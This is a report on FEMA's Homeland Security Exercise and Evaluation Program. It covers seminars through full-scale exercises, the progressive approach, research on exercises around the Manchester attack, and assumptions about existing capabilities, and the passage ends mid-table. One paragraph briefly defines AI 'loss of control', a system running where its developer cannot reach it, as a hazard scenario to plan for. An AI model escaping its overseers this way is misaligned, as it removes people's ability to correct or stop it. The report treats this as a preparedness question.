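# From Seminars to Full-Scale Exercises: HSEEP's Progression and What It Assumes About Capabilities

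## What is HSEEP, and what are its seven kinds of exercise?

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) is the common method that American governments, health departments, utilities and companies use to plan, run and evaluate emergency exercises. It is mainly a handbook of principles, definitions, meeting agendas and templates, which practitioners call "the doctrine". The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that coordinates federal help in disasters, publishes it. The current edition is *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020).

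The first HSEEP volume came out in 2002, according to DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) Volume I* (2007), and several more followed with sample materials and detailed instructions. At that stage, FEMA's web page *HSEEP Mission* described the method as a "national standard for all exercises". FEMA's *HSEEP Revision Fact Sheet* (2012) later announced an emphasis on flexibility rather than compliance, and the agency combined the separate volumes into a single book, which appeared in April 2013. A new edition replaced it on 5 February 2020, according to FEMA's *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020).

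HSEEP is guidance for most users, and FEMA encourages them to adapt it, but recipients of certain FEMA grants must submit HSEEP paperwork. Many states have adopted it as their usual practice. The Alabama Department of Public Health's *HSEEP* page lists the doctrine's principles as the ones the department uses, and *HSEM Exercise Program*, from Minnesota's emergency management agency (HSEM), recommends the method to local governments. The doctrine is also intended for the private sector, and WaterISAC's *FEMA Releases Revised Exercise Program Doctrine* (2020) shared the new edition with water utilities.

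A change in 2020 widened HSEEP's audience further. The National Preparedness Goal, a federal policy document, lists 32 "core capabilities" that the country should have, and earlier exercise guidance relied on that list. FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) 2020 Revision Information Sheet* (2020) explains that the doctrine now refers to preparedness goals more generally. A hospital or software company that does not use the federal list can therefore run an HSEEP exercise on capabilities it has defined itself.

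### The basic terms

FEMA defines an exercise as an event or activity, "delivered through discussion or action", that serves to "develop, assess, or validate" plans, policies, procedures and capabilities. This is broader than the everyday meaning of the word, and even a morning of lectures counts if its organisers use it for one of those purposes. A city needs an existing plan before it can validate one, but to develop a plan it needs people who understand the problem and a day of their time.

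The same document defines a *capability* as the means to accomplish a mission or function by performing related tasks, under stated conditions, to a target level. Equipment alone does not meet the definition. If a city owns a mass-notification system but nobody on the night shift can log in to it, the city lacks the capability to alert the public at night.

FEMA uses *plan* throughout the doctrine but never defines it. In emergency management, a plan is usually a written document that sets out who will do what if a certain kind of event occurs, on whose authority and with which resources. A city's main plan is its Emergency Operations Plan, which usually has annexes for particular functions such as communications. A procedure is narrower and gives the steps that one person or unit follows to carry out a task.

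After an exercise, the evaluators write an *after-action report*. It gives an overview of the event, analyses how the players performed, and sorts the observations into strengths and areas for improvement. An accompanying *improvement plan* lists corrective actions, each with an owner and a deadline. Practitioners treat the two as one document, the AAR/IP, and FEMA names it as an outcome of all seven types of exercise.

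The last term, *loss of control*, comes from AI safety and does not appear in HSEEP. It means a situation in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is hard or impossible. An example would be a program that keeps running on computers its developer cannot find or reach, but not one that misbehaves only until its operator switches it off. FEMA wrote the doctrine for all hazards, so planners can build a scenario around loss of control as freely as around a flood. For a flood, they can draw on rescue crews, warning systems and annexes that people have revised for decades, but it is an open question which of these exist for an AI system beyond control.

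### Who does what in an exercise

A planning team starts with objectives, then writes a scenario to fit them. Its members normally do not take part as players because they know the scenario in advance. The team may hold up to five kinds of planning meeting. The first covers the exercise's concept and objectives, and FEMA wants no major changes to the design after the final one.

During an exercise, *players* discuss or perform what they would do in their real jobs. A *facilitator* leads them if the exercise is a discussion. If they act in real time, *controllers* manage the pace, and *simulators* phone or write to them on behalf of agencies that are not taking part. *Evaluators* watch and take notes using a guide the planning team has prepared. As soon as play ends, the players gather for a "hotwash", a quick group review of what went well or badly, whose notes go into the after-action report.

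FEMA sorts exercises into two categories. In *discussion-based exercises* (seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games), players talk or make decisions, and no crews or equipment move. In *operations-based exercises* (drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises), players respond in real time. A jurisdiction usually combines several types in a series that grows more complex over multiple years, which FEMA calls the *progressive approach*.

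| Type | Purpose | Who takes part, and what they do | What must exist beforehand | What it produces, besides an AAR/IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Give people a shared understanding of plans, authorities, resources or ideas | A group of any size listens to presenters or a panel, with little interaction | Something to explain, which may be a plan or only an idea for one | A report of the discussion and, where useful, action items |
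| Workshop | Build a product, often a plan, procedure or agreement | Stakeholders draft and negotiate, often in breakout groups | A specific issue and a clear idea of the product; the plan itself can be missing | Draft plans, operating procedures, mutual aid agreements |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through a scenario to find strengths and weaknesses | People who hold the relevant roles work on problems that a facilitator sets | A scenario, and normally a current plan to compare it with | Recommended revisions to plans, policies and procedures |
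| Game | Explore the consequences of decisions | Players, often in two or more teams, decide under rules and see what follows | Rules, data and some way to work out consequences | Judgements on strategies, plans and resource needs |
| Drill | Validate one function | Staff of a single organisation perform the task | Clear plans, procedures and protocols, and a standard to measure against | A measured result; a view on whether staff need more training |
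| Functional exercise | Evaluate several functions under realistic time pressure | Managers and their staffs respond to scripted events; movement in the field is usually simulated | Established plans and a command staff to apply them | An analysis of how the command centre and its staff performed |
| Full-scale exercise | Put plans into practice across agencies, in the field | Responders and commanders mobilise, sometimes with actors as casualties | Plans, trained crews and equipment, and usually some smaller exercises first | Evidence on whether the plans work and what resources they take |

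FEMA explicitly states a precondition only for the drill, where clearly defined plans, procedures and protocols "need to be in place". The other entries in the fourth column are inferences from the purpose and structure FEMA gives for each type.

### Central City's fifteen minutes

The types of exercise are easier to tell apart when they are compared on the same task. In an example from the HSEEP doctrine of a well-written objective, the staff of a fictional Central City must demonstrate that they can "receive, develop, and disseminate a public alert" about a hazardous-materials spill. They must use the city's notification system, follow the Communications Annex of the Emergency Operations Plan, and finish within 15 minutes of initial notification.

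The sentence assumes that someone will receive the first report and that someone has the authority to word and release a warning. It also assumes that the system works, the annex exists, and everyone agrees on when timing begins.

FEMA tells the reader nothing more about how the alert would go. **Every further detail of Central City below (its officials, its faults, its times in minutes) is invented for illustration.**

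### The discussion-based types

A *seminar* is mostly lecture. Suppose Central City's emergency manager invites the fire department, the police and the press office to a presentation on the Communications Annex. Over coffee, a fire captain mentions that in his department the commander at the scene orders public alerts. The annex gives that decision to the emergency manager. The city has found a real misunderstanding in one morning, but only by luck. FEMA lists limited feedback from participants as a normal feature of seminars, and if the captain hadn't spoken up, his mistake would have gone unnoticed. The seminar doesn't show whether the city can meet the 15-minute limit, though more people now know about it.

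A city with no annex could also hold a seminar. FEMA recommends seminars as a starting point for developing plans, and one of the goals it gives participants is to set objectives for future capabilities. The city's officials might listen to officials from three neighbouring cities describe how they warn residents, then list what their own city lacks.

Participants in a *workshop* produce a document. FEMA's examples include emergency operations plans, standard operating procedures and mutual aid agreements, in which jurisdictions promise to lend each other crews and equipment. In Central City the same officials meet again to write alert templates for the six chemicals that trucks most often carry through town. The press officer wants to approve each alert before it goes out, but the fire department does not want any alert to wait for her. They settle on wording for the six chemicals that she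 approves in advance, and she keeps her veto over all other alerts.

In that hour, the participants discovered a conflict over authority and resolved it on paper. They left a good deal unexamined, including whether the templates fit the notification system's character limit and what would happen with a seventh chemical. A workshop is good for producing text on questions that participants already know they have.

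Real events do not always match FEMA's labels. The Maryland Department of Emergency Management ran a full-day workshop on its new plan for disaster assistance centres, where survivors apply for help. According to WGMD's *Maryland Reviews Plan to Improve Disaster Assistance and Recovery*, the stated aim was to validate, refine and enhance the plan. Participants practised coordination between levels of government, tested arrangements for staffing and communications, and looked for gaps in resources and capabilities. By FEMA's descriptions, much of that day was closer to a tabletop exercise than to a workshop. An event's name is therefore weak evidence of what its participants did, and readers of after-action reports should look at the activities instead.

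A *tabletop exercise* adds a scenario. The facilitator describes an event at a simulated time and gives the group a series of problems to work through. FEMA wants players reminded that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", so that they will admit what they do not know.

The facilitator describes a scenario in Central City. At 2:10 on a Sunday morning, a tanker overturns beside the rail yard, and the driver reports a smell he cannot identify. The facilitator asks who hears of it first and what that person does. The duty officer says he would look for the right template, but there is none, because the cargo is not one of the six that have templates. He would then call the press officer for approval. She is on a plane and the annex names no deputy, so nobody has the authority to release the alert for the next four hours.

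The tabletop scenario brought this out by making the players follow one case to its end. It hadn't come up in the workshop, and a lecture probably wouldn't have brought it out either. The tabletop is much weaker on timing. When the facilitator asks how long the alert would take with the press officer at home and the duty officer answers "ten minutes", the evaluator is recording only his opinion of the time.

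For this reason, FEMA's word *validate* needs careful reading. In the doctrine's general description, discussion-based exercises familiarise players with plans or develop new ones, and operations-based exercises validate them. But the doctrine also lists validating plans and procedures among the goals for tabletop players and the outcomes of a game. A discussion can show that a plan contradicts itself, is incomplete, or depends on someone who may be unavailable, but it cannot show that people are able to carry the plan out. An after-action report that calls a plan "validated" by a tabletop exercise should not convince anyone that they can.

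In a *game*, unlike a tabletop exercise, players' decisions change what they face next. Players act within rules, and either the designers script the branches in advance or a referee or model works out the result during play. The pace can be slow and deliberate or fast and stressful. FEMA emphasizes finding the critical decision points because evaluators learn from them.

Central City's game has two teams, one spill and a simple model of how the gas drifts. The first team alerts the public at minute 6, without knowing the chemical, and tells everyone within two miles to stay indoors. The second waits until the fire department has identified the cargo, and at minute 14 sends precise instructions to a much smaller area. Both teams meet the objective, but in the model the gas reaches the nearest apartment block at minute 11, three minutes before the second team's alert.

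The game has shown that the 15 minutes allowed by the objective may be too long. The seminar and the workshop took that number as given, and both teams would have passed if judged on time alone. But the finding depends on the game's model. With a lighter wind, the second team would have done better, because it would have protected everyone in danger without frightening half the city. The game also didn't test whether the city's system can send an alert, since the players "sent" theirs by handing a card to the referee.

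### The operations-based types

A *drill* covers one function in one organisation, gives immediate feedback, and measures the result against an established standard. Organisations also use drills to train people on new equipment or to keep up existing skills.

An evaluator hands Central City's duty officer a sheet with the facts of a spill and starts a stopwatch. The officer's first login fails because his password has expired. He gets in on the second attempt, but the message template is too long for the system, so he has to trim it by hand. The message reaches a test list of staff telephones after nine minutes.

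The drill exposed two faults that hours of conversation had missed because nobody had tried to log in. Nine minutes is also the first measured figure in the story, but favorable conditions helped produce it. FEMA describes a drill as "performance in isolation", and the duty officer knew that the sheet was coming, received complete and correct facts, and had nothing else to do. The drill timed only one step in a longer process. It also didn't settle who may approve an alert when the press officer is away, since the evaluator had told the duty officer to go ahead.

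In a *functional exercise* the whole command staff works in real time, usually in an emergency operations centre, the room from which senior officials coordinate a response. Field crews are only simulated by telephone, which keeps the cost down. The controllers work from a Master Scenario Events List, a timeline of scripted events and the action they expect from a player in response to each. They deliver every event as an *inject*, which is a call, email or radio message from someone outside the room.

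Central City's staff now has to produce its alert while the mayor is on one line and a hospital is on another, asking what kind of casualties to expect. The alert goes out after 22 minutes. The evaluators reconstruct the sequence and find that drafting took four minutes, and that the draft then sat for eleven minutes in the inbox of the press officer, who was busy with calls from reporters. Neither the drill nor the tabletop exercise could have produced that delay, because it arose from one person having two duties at once.

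If players don't do what the controllers expected, FEMA allows a *contingency inject*, an extra prompt that gives them another chance to meet the objective. For example, a simulated resident might call at minute 16 to ask why her eyes are stinging. The prompt allows later events in the script to take place. But an alert issued after such a call is poor evidence that the staff would have remembered it unprompted, so evaluators need to record the prompt along with the time.

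A *full-scale exercise* is typically the most complex and expensive of the seven. Several agencies move real people and equipment, often under the Incident Command System, the standard American structure for managing an emergency scene. Actors may play casualties, with cards listing the symptoms each should show. FEMA says the purpose is to implement and analyse plans that participants may have developed in discussions and then honed in smaller exercises.

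For the exercise, a tanker stands in Central City's rail yard with a smoke machine beside it. A firefighter in a breathing mask reads the placard and radios the name of the chemical, but the dispatcher mishears it. The alert goes out with the wrong advice, 14 minutes after the dispatcher passed the report to the emergency manager and 21 minutes after the driver's first call. Whether the city met its objective depends on which of those two events counts as "initial notification". Everybody in the earlier exercises had read that phrase, but nobody had needed to settle what it meant until the alert could be timed from two different starting points.

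Even this kind of exercise leaves some things untested. Fire Engineering's *The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* shows a hazardous-materials team after it has closed a leaking valve on an ammonia delivery truck. According to the caption, the organisers compressed the distances because they were short of space, so an evaluator should not read much into how long the crew took to reach the truck. FEMA also advises organisers to announce any exercise in public view beforehand, so that passers-by do not panic. The precaution is sensible, but it means that Central City learns nothing about how residents would react to an unexpected warning.

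The outcome of all this effort may be a return to the simplest format. FEMA's model of a corrective action also concerns Central City: the organisations that respond to hazardous-materials incidents are confused about their roles, and the remedy is a seminar. (The sample sets 1 September 2020 as the deadline for final planning and 15 September for deciding whom to invite, which suggests that the model could do with some corrective action of its own.)

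### The doctrine's standing in October 2026

In the 2020 edition, FEMA commits its National Exercise Division to review the doctrine "every six years, or as needed". The six years ended early in 2026, but a review may not lead to a new edition.

In the previous round of revision, FEMA asked practitioners for comments twice in 2019, first from 1 July to 15 August and then, on a first draft, from 1 to 21 October, according to NACCHO's notice to local health officials, *FEMA Seeks Feedback on Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program HSEEP Doctrine*. FEMA published the new edition in February 2020, six years and ten months after the 2013 one. Another interval of the same length would end in December 2026.

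No successor to the 2020 edition seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and there is no sign of a comparable call for comments on the doctrine. FEMA's undated training page, *The NSEC Foundation Program*, bases its course material on the 2020 text and mentions no later edition. This report therefore treats the 2020 edition as the doctrine in force.

In a Federal Register notice of June 2026, FEMA invited comments until 17 August on "HSEEP documentation". The agency was seeking permission to keep using three existing forms, not proposing to revise HSEEP. One form is for after-action reports and improvement plans, one is for multi-year preparedness plans, and one is for governments requesting support from the National Exercise Program. FEMA expects 253 state, local and tribal governments to file 471 responses a year, which would take 14,458 hours in total, or about 31 hours per response.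 The request looks routine, since FEMA published a similar notice for the same collection three years earlier, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023). The figure of 253 counts only the governments that report to FEMA on these forms, not all the organisations that use the method.

A new definition of emergency management may eventually matter more. Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, reported that FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, issued a memorandum in late September 2026 defining emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services", meant to keep people and property safe and essential work going. HSEEP addresses what FEMA calls the whole community, which includes families, businesses, schools and charities as well as every level of government. Hamilton's definition sounds narrower. If FEMA adopts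 it in the next edition of HSEEP, the list of people planners are supposed to invite could be the first thing to change.

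## Why do exercises run from discussion to full scale, and does the order help?

In most exercise programmes, people talk through a plan before they try it in the field. In FEMA's progressive approach, each exercise should also build on the one before. Much of this advice is common sense, but it combines claims that need separate support, because exercises might prepare people well in any order.

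### The reasons for starting with talk

The simplest reason to start with discussion is money. A full-scale exercise takes crews and vehicles away from other work, while a tabletop needs a room and a few hours of people's time. In the invented story of Central City, tabletop players found that nobody could approve an alert while the press officer was on a plane. If the city had skipped the tabletop and discovered this during a full-scale exercise in the rail yard, several agencies would have waited beside a smoking tanker while the duty officer looked for someone with authority. Whether the controllers stopped the exercise or made up an approval to keep it moving, the city would have paid for a full-scale exercise to learn something a conversation can reveal. FEMA's training course *IS-120.A An Introduction to Exercises* also says that a tabletop tests existing plans without the cost of deploying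 resources.

The course adds that players can work through a problem under less pressure in a tabletop than in an operations-based exercise. A duty officer who has never read the Communications Annex will not learn much from it while two telephones are ringing. If he has already talked it through, a functional exercise can show whether he can use it while handling calls.

Starting small also makes later results easier to interpret. When an alert is delayed in a full-scale exercise, the plan may be wrong, the staff may not know the plan, or the equipment may have failed. Earlier exercises can rule out some of these explanations before a full-scale exercise tests the plan, staff, and equipment together.

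Finally, the lessons from each exercise are supposed to improve the next. DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program Volume I* (2007) describes how organisations check their corrective actions in later exercises. Central City could find in March that the press officer has no deputy, name one by June and test the arrangement in the autumn. But somebody has to make the corrections between exercises. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, a study of British health workers after a terrorist attack, cite earlier research in which exercises and real incidents kept producing the same lessons. They take this as a sign that organisations often fail to act on those lessons. If Central City never names a deputy, its later exercises will reveal the same gap at greater expense.

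These reasons favour cheap, simple exercises, which can include drills as well as discussions. In a drill attended only by an evaluator with a stopwatch, Central City's duty officer discovered that his alert template was too long for the notification system. A roomful of officials had already spent a workshop writing templates, and they would have known the limit before they started if the drill had come first.

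Skryabina and colleagues also cite exercises, including a no-notice mass-vaccination exercise in Philadelphia, where practice under pressure exposed errors that discussions and normal work had missed. Errors of this kind stay in place while a city spends two years on seminars, workshops and tabletops.

### From "building-block" to "progressive"

The 2007 volume called the series a "building-block approach." DHS treated discussion-based exercises as the normal starting point, with workshops as the "second tier" after seminars. Operations-based exercises followed the discussion-based ones.

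*IS-120.A An Introduction to Exercises* was stricter. In a quiz question on which progression best illustrates the building-block approach, the correct answer lists all seven types in this order: seminar, workshop, tabletop, game, drill, functional exercise, full-scale exercise. One of the wrong answers begins with a workshop followed by a seminar. Yet the course's explanation of the correct answer requires only that each exercise reflect the lessons of earlier, related ones and that complexity increase, and many other sequences would meet those requirements.

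DHS's worked example does not follow the full progression step by step. A region learns from several after-action reports that its agencies have trouble communicating. It rewrites its communications procedures, buys equipment and sends people on training courses. Then it holds a seminar on the new procedures, followed by tabletops about a bomb attack, several functional exercises involving different jurisdictions and agencies, and one full-scale exercise. The region skips the workshop, the game and the drill, and it repeats the functional exercise. The whole series also responds to faults that earlier exercises had found.

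The 2020 text keeps the rising complexity but adds that progressive planning "does not always imply a linear progression of exercise types". The word "always" implies that a linear progression is still an ordinary route. FEMA changed less here than the new name suggests, since the 2007 example had already left out steps. The newer wording mainly makes it harder to read the list of seven types as a set of required steps.

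Exercises can also become more complex without changing type. DHS distinguished a basic tabletop, in which players discuss a fixed scenario, from an advanced one, in which a controller delivers messages that change the scenario during the discussion. Central City could progress this way by running a basic tabletop with one department and then an advanced one with six.

### Choosing a type, and leaving the usual order

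FEMA tells planners to choose the type of exercise by its purpose. A discussion-based exercise may be appropriate if they want people to review and discuss a new plan, and an operations-based one if they want to know whether responders can carry it out. DHS asked planners to consider which capabilities they wanted to validate, what training and exercises they had already held, and what resources they had.

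In practice, this means choosing an exercise based on what the city does not know. If officials disagree about who may release an alert, they need a discussion. If they agree but nobody has timed how long a release takes, they need a drill.

*IS-120.A An Introduction to Exercises* illustrates the choice with two emergency planners in a fictional town, Jonesville. The previous year, the town held drills and functional exercises about chemical agents. Since then it has dealt with many of the problems they revealed, bought its equipment and trained its teams. Jim now wants a full-scale exercise at two new chemical plants, but Mary worries about coordinating at least ten departments. Jim answers that the fire department, the police and the hospitals have each improved, but nobody has seen them work together. His argument is good because the smaller exercises could not have shown how well they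 do so.

The doctrine also expects schedules to change. FEMA wants programme managers to report regularly on what their exercises have found, partly so that planners can revise the objectives and timetable. Some departures from the usual order are easy to justify, though others may be unwise.

A city can skip a step if it already knows what that step would show. Staff who used the Communications Annex in a real spill last month do not need a seminar to introduce it. Repeating a step makes sense after a correction. The facilitator has to run the scenario with the press officer on a plane again to find out whether naming a deputy solved the problem. Going back to an earlier step makes sense when an exercise exposes a fault in the plan itself. Central City's full-scale exercise revealed that nobody had settled what "initial notification" meant, which the city could do in an hour's workshop but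 not by repeating the full-scale exercise.

According to Skryabina and colleagues, NHS England's standards require hospitals to hold a communication exercise every six months, a desktop exercise every year, and both a command post exercise and a major live exercise every three years. Regular practice helps an organisation whose staff keep changing. But a hospital can meet all four deadlines without applying anything it learned in the desktop exercise to the live one.

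### How much time the series takes

In 2007, DHS published sample timelines for each category of exercise and expected planners to adjust them. A drill for one duty officer, for example, is unlikely to need seven months of preparation.

| Milestone | Discussion-based exercise | Operations-based exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the budget and choose the planning team | 5 months before | At least 7 months before |
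| Hold the initial planning conference | 3 months before | At least 6 months before |
| Hold the mid-term planning conference | Not in the timeline | At least 3 months before |
| Hold the final planning conference | 6 weeks before | At least 6 weeks before |
| Send the draft after-action report to the sponsor | 4 weeks after | 4 weeks after |

The final report on a discussion-based exercise comes two months after the event. A city that waits for it before planning an operations-based exercise leaves at least nine months between the two exercises. The pair takes at least 14 months from the first budget to the day of the second exercise.

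Planners can overlap the two timelines to a degree. They settle the design of the operations-based exercise at the final planning conference, so lessons from a tabletop held less than six weeks before the exercise will probably come too late to change anything major.

*IS-120.A An Introduction to Exercises* describes exercises as varying widely in cost, and DHS advises managers to base early budgets on worst-case scenarios and the previous year's figures. The course's one rough measure of staff time is the number of planning conferences. Discussion-based exercises typically need one or two, and operations-based exercises generally need three to five.

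### Whether exercises helped in Manchester

The same course quotes Rudolph Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, as evidence that exercises work. He said that practising for other disasters had left the city far better prepared for airliners used as missiles. Such testimony is common but hard to check. Mass-casualty attacks are rare and unpredictable, so researchers can seldom compare responders who have recently taken part in an exercise with colleagues who have not.

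Two exercises in Manchester gave them that chance. On 22 March 2017, 108 health workers, mainly commanders, attended Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop. They talked through two simultaneous incidents with about 400 casualties, using a new plan that assigned set numbers of patients to each hospital. A week later, Exercise Socrates tested the plan in real time by simulating a bombing and firearms attack at Manchester airport with 187 casualties. Ambulance staff distributed the imaginary patients among hospitals and sent their details ahead, and hospital staff practised triage and planned care.

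On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

Skryabina and colleagues ran an online survey of responders between August and December 2017 and interviewed 21 of them by telephone. Of the 86 survey respondents, 79 had worked on the Manchester attack and the rest had responded to two attacks in London. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not.

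The researchers compared the two groups on 18 measures, covering roles, training, communication, equipment, resources and performance. Only people's ratings of their own training differed significantly, averaging 3.61 among those who had attended an exercise and 3.06 among the others. With 18 comparisons, chance alone would produce about one "significant" difference at the usual threshold, but this one (p = 0.001) remains significant after a standard correction for the number of tests. However, it reflects how well prepared people felt, and the two groups rated their own performance on the night almost the same, at 4.06 and 3.94 on average.

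That may mean that the exercises made little difference to performance. It may also mean that people who had attended an exercise guided those who had not. One interviewee recalled colleagues who had missed the exercises saying they were glad the interviewee was there, "because you knew what you were doing". If so, comparing the two groups would understate the effect of the exercises. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

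The interviews are more informative because they describe particular decisions. One responder had learned from the exercise to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, and was certain this had changed who went to surgery first. Another said staff had fixed some basic problems before the attack, so they could concentrate on getting blood to patients.

The largest change involved the distribution plan, which was still in development. One interviewee said that officials would not have used it that night without the confidence they had gained from Socrates. Because the plan already set how many patients each hospital could take, ambulance control did not have to phone each one to ask.

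Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. That is too strong for a study based on volunteers' self-reports, collected in interviews at least four months after the attack. Three of the five authors worked for the public health department involved in the exercises, though not on the teams that delivered them. Still, the interviews make it credible that a recent exercise with a similar scenario and the same plan improved some decisions. It is unknown whether the effect would have lasted longer than two months, and one participant wondered about that too.

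In the same study, 24 of the 28 respondents who had attended Socrates (86%) said that it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with five of the 13 who had attended Elsa, the tabletop (38%). This gap may not be due to the type of exercise, because Elsa was aimed mainly at commanders, while most of the survey respondents had operational roles, and Socrates had a scenario closer to the real attack. The researchers also considered the groups too small for a detailed comparison of the two types.

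### What research on tabletops adds

*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* is a scoping review, which maps the research on a subject without calculating an overall effect. Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) screened 2,441 records and included 13 studies from nine countries. The studies that reported participant numbers had between 12 and 230. Only one of the 13 was a randomised controlled trial, with 83 paramedic students in Thailand.

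The reviewers sorted the results using the Kirkpatrick model, a common scheme for evaluating training. Its four levels are whether participants liked the training, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether the organisation's results improved. The reviewers added a level for performance during the exercise. Ten studies measured reactions, ten measured learning and eight measured performance during the exercise. Only two examined later behaviour and three examined organisational results. One study tested what participants remembered a week later.

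Researchers have therefore studied what people think and know around the time of a tabletop much more often than what they do months later. The two studies of behaviour do not fill this gap. One followed 16 doctors in Sweden, some of whom went on to roles such as departmental preparedness coordinator. That is a welcome outcome, but it is little evidence of how they would perform in an emergency.

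The other study of behaviour is also by Skryabina and colleagues and concerns the Manchester response, so it cannot independently confirm what they found there. The exercise it examines may not have been a tabletop. Prashanth and colleagues say it simulated a suicide bombing combined with a firearms attack and used the Emergo Train System. Those details match Exercise Socrates, which Skryabina and colleagues classify as operations-based. If Prashanth and colleagues counted Socrates as a tabletop, they have little evidence left that tabletops change conduct in a real emergency.

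The review is more useful on how exercise type fits purpose. Prashanth and colleagues found that exercises with the same label served different purposes. Some rehearsed a fixed procedure for sorting casualties, some trained teams to make decisions, and others tested coordination among agencies. Their designers therefore measured different things, from the accuracy of individual triage decisions to changes in hospital preparedness.

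This supports FEMA's advice to begin with a purpose and is a reason to distrust any general claim that "tabletops work". It does not show that the wrong type of exercise would have produced worse results. For many purposes, though, no experiment is needed, because some types of exercise plainly cannot achieve them.

### The evidence for the order itself

There is much less evidence that the order helps. Skryabina and colleagues cite several sources that recommend tabletops before more complicated exercises, including a World Health Organization manual. These recommendations carry some weight because they reflect what experienced planners believe, but they are not tests of whether the order helps.

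Manchester followed the recommended order but barely tested the argument that each exercise's corrections improve the next. A tabletop, Elsa, introduced the new plan, and an operations-based exercise, Socrates, tested it only a week later. That was too little time for a normal after-action report and far less than the six weeks that DHS's timeline leaves after the final planning conference. If Elsa made Socrates more useful, it probably did so by making commanders familiar with the plan.

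Eight survey respondents had attended both exercises. Five of them said that Socrates made a difference and three said that Elsa did. The published counts do not show whether anyone credited both, so between five and eight found at least one exercise helpful. Among the 20 who had attended Socrates alone, 19 found it helpful. The numbers are too small, and people's jobs too varied, to show that the tabletop added nothing, but they also do not show that it made the second exercise more valuable.

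The scoping review cannot settle the matter either, because Prashanth and colleagues examined how people design, run and evaluate tabletops, not what should come before or after one.

A fair test would need similar towns with the same new plan and budget. Half would hold a tabletop exercise and then a functional one, and the other half would reverse the order. Evaluators who did not know which town had done what would then give every town the same unfamiliar simulated emergency and measure the response. A third group could spend its whole budget on functional exercises, to check whether the tabletop was worth holding.

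Neither the Manchester study nor the review makes this comparison. The case for the usual order therefore rests on the arguments about cost, pressure and correction, which are good enough to make it a sensible default. A planner with a specific reason to hold the drill before the workshop would lose no benefit that either study has measured.

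## Where does HSEEP assume that plans and capabilities already exist?

A city can hold its exercises in almost any order, but each one needs something to work on. In parts of the 2020 doctrine, FEMA writes as if the city always has a finished plan and the trained people and equipment to carry it out. In other parts, it expects players to create the plan themselves. Planners can ignore this difference when the hazard is familiar, but in an emergency that nobody has handled before, it determines whether HSEEP is useful before anyone has developed a response.

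### Testing what a city already has

HSEEP states this assumption most clearly in its advice on multi-year programmes, where FEMA describes jurisdictions that "address known shortfalls prior to exercising capabilities". Suppose Central City knows that its notification system cannot reach mobile phones. Following this advice, it buys the missing software and then holds the exercise. This is sensible because exercising first would only confirm a gap the city already knows about. But if the city lacks a whole capability, following the same advice means postponing the exercise until someone has created that capability by other means.

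The advice covers only "known" shortfalls, so exercises can still uncover ones that nobody suspected. FEMA also counts workshops as exercises, so a city that drafts a missing procedure in a workshop is both fixing a shortfall and holding an exercise. The advice therefore makes sense only if "exercising" a capability means testing it.

FEMA places exercises late in its preparedness cycle, after planning, organising, equipping and training. DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007) explained the reason more explicitly, saying that exercises let people "practice and test capabilities that have been built up" through planning, training and buying equipment.

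The advice on objectives tends toward the same assumption. FEMA wants every objective to be achievable and the scenario to challenge participants while still letting them meet the objectives. A planner who knows that no official can order a chemical plant to close will hesitate to write an objective that depends on closing it. FEMA does not forbid such an objective, but a planner who follows the guidance literally will probably choose one the players can already meet.

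Evaluators then work from an *exercise evaluation guide*, a form on which the planning team lists capability targets and critical tasks. A *capability target* is a performance threshold that the jurisdiction sets for itself, and a *critical task* is a distinct action needed to reach it. FEMA says that planners may take critical tasks from operations plans, standard operating procedures or discipline-specific standards, and that these tasks reflect the kinds of activity that emergency managers "routinely plan for". A town with no plan for chemical spills can therefore take tasks from fire service standards. If an emergency has neither a local plan nor a professional standard, the planning team has to invent the tasks, and FEMA gives no method for doing so.

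After the exercise, evaluators compare what happened with what was "supposed to happen based on current plans, policies, and procedures". This is how an evaluator would notice that the duty officer had skipped a step in the Communications Annex. If the city had no annex, she could still report its absence, which might be the most useful finding of the day. But without a written account of the steps he should have taken, she would have to judge him by her own experience.

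### How to measure a gap

FEMA's example of a capability target leaves blanks for the numbers. Responders must "assess, contain, and begin clean up" of hazardous releases from a chosen number of sites within a chosen time after an incident. FEMA calls the actions the critical task, the number of sites the impact (how much responders must handle), and the time limit the timeframe.

Suppose Central City fills in the blanks with four hours and three sites. In a full-scale exercise, its crews deal with two sites inside four hours and reach the same point at the third after six and a half. The city can express its shortfall in two ways:

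- At the deadline: 3 sites required − 2 sites handled = 1 site short.
- At the last site: 6.5 hours taken − 4 hours allowed = 2.5 hours late.

If the crews handled the first two sites well but had nobody to send to the third, the city may need another crew. If they lost time looking for equipment, the city may only need a better-organised truck.

Both results depend on the city's target as well as its crews. If the target had been two sites, the same exercise would have shown no gap. A jurisdiction can therefore close a gap by lowering its target, without improving its capabilities, so anyone comparing two cities' gaps should look at their targets first.

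If Central City had no hazardous-materials team, it would handle no sites and fall three short. The city could still calculate this gap, but the number would be much less informative because it could mean that the city needs its own team, a contract with a neighbour or legal authority to enter the rail yard.

Without a target, an evaluator could not calculate a shortfall. She could write that crews contained two sites in four hours, but not whether that was enough. She probably would not time an action that nobody had thought to list. She could still describe a problem in words, since FEMA lets after-action reports include outcomes that fell short of "expectations or intent".

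### Performance gaps, absent capabilities and unlisted capabilities

Officials use the word "gap" for several situations that need different remedies. The examples below are again invented.

| Situation | What it means | Example in Central City | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance gap | The capability exists but falls short of its target | Crews contain two sites in four hours instead of three | The city finds out why and adds practice, staff or equipment |
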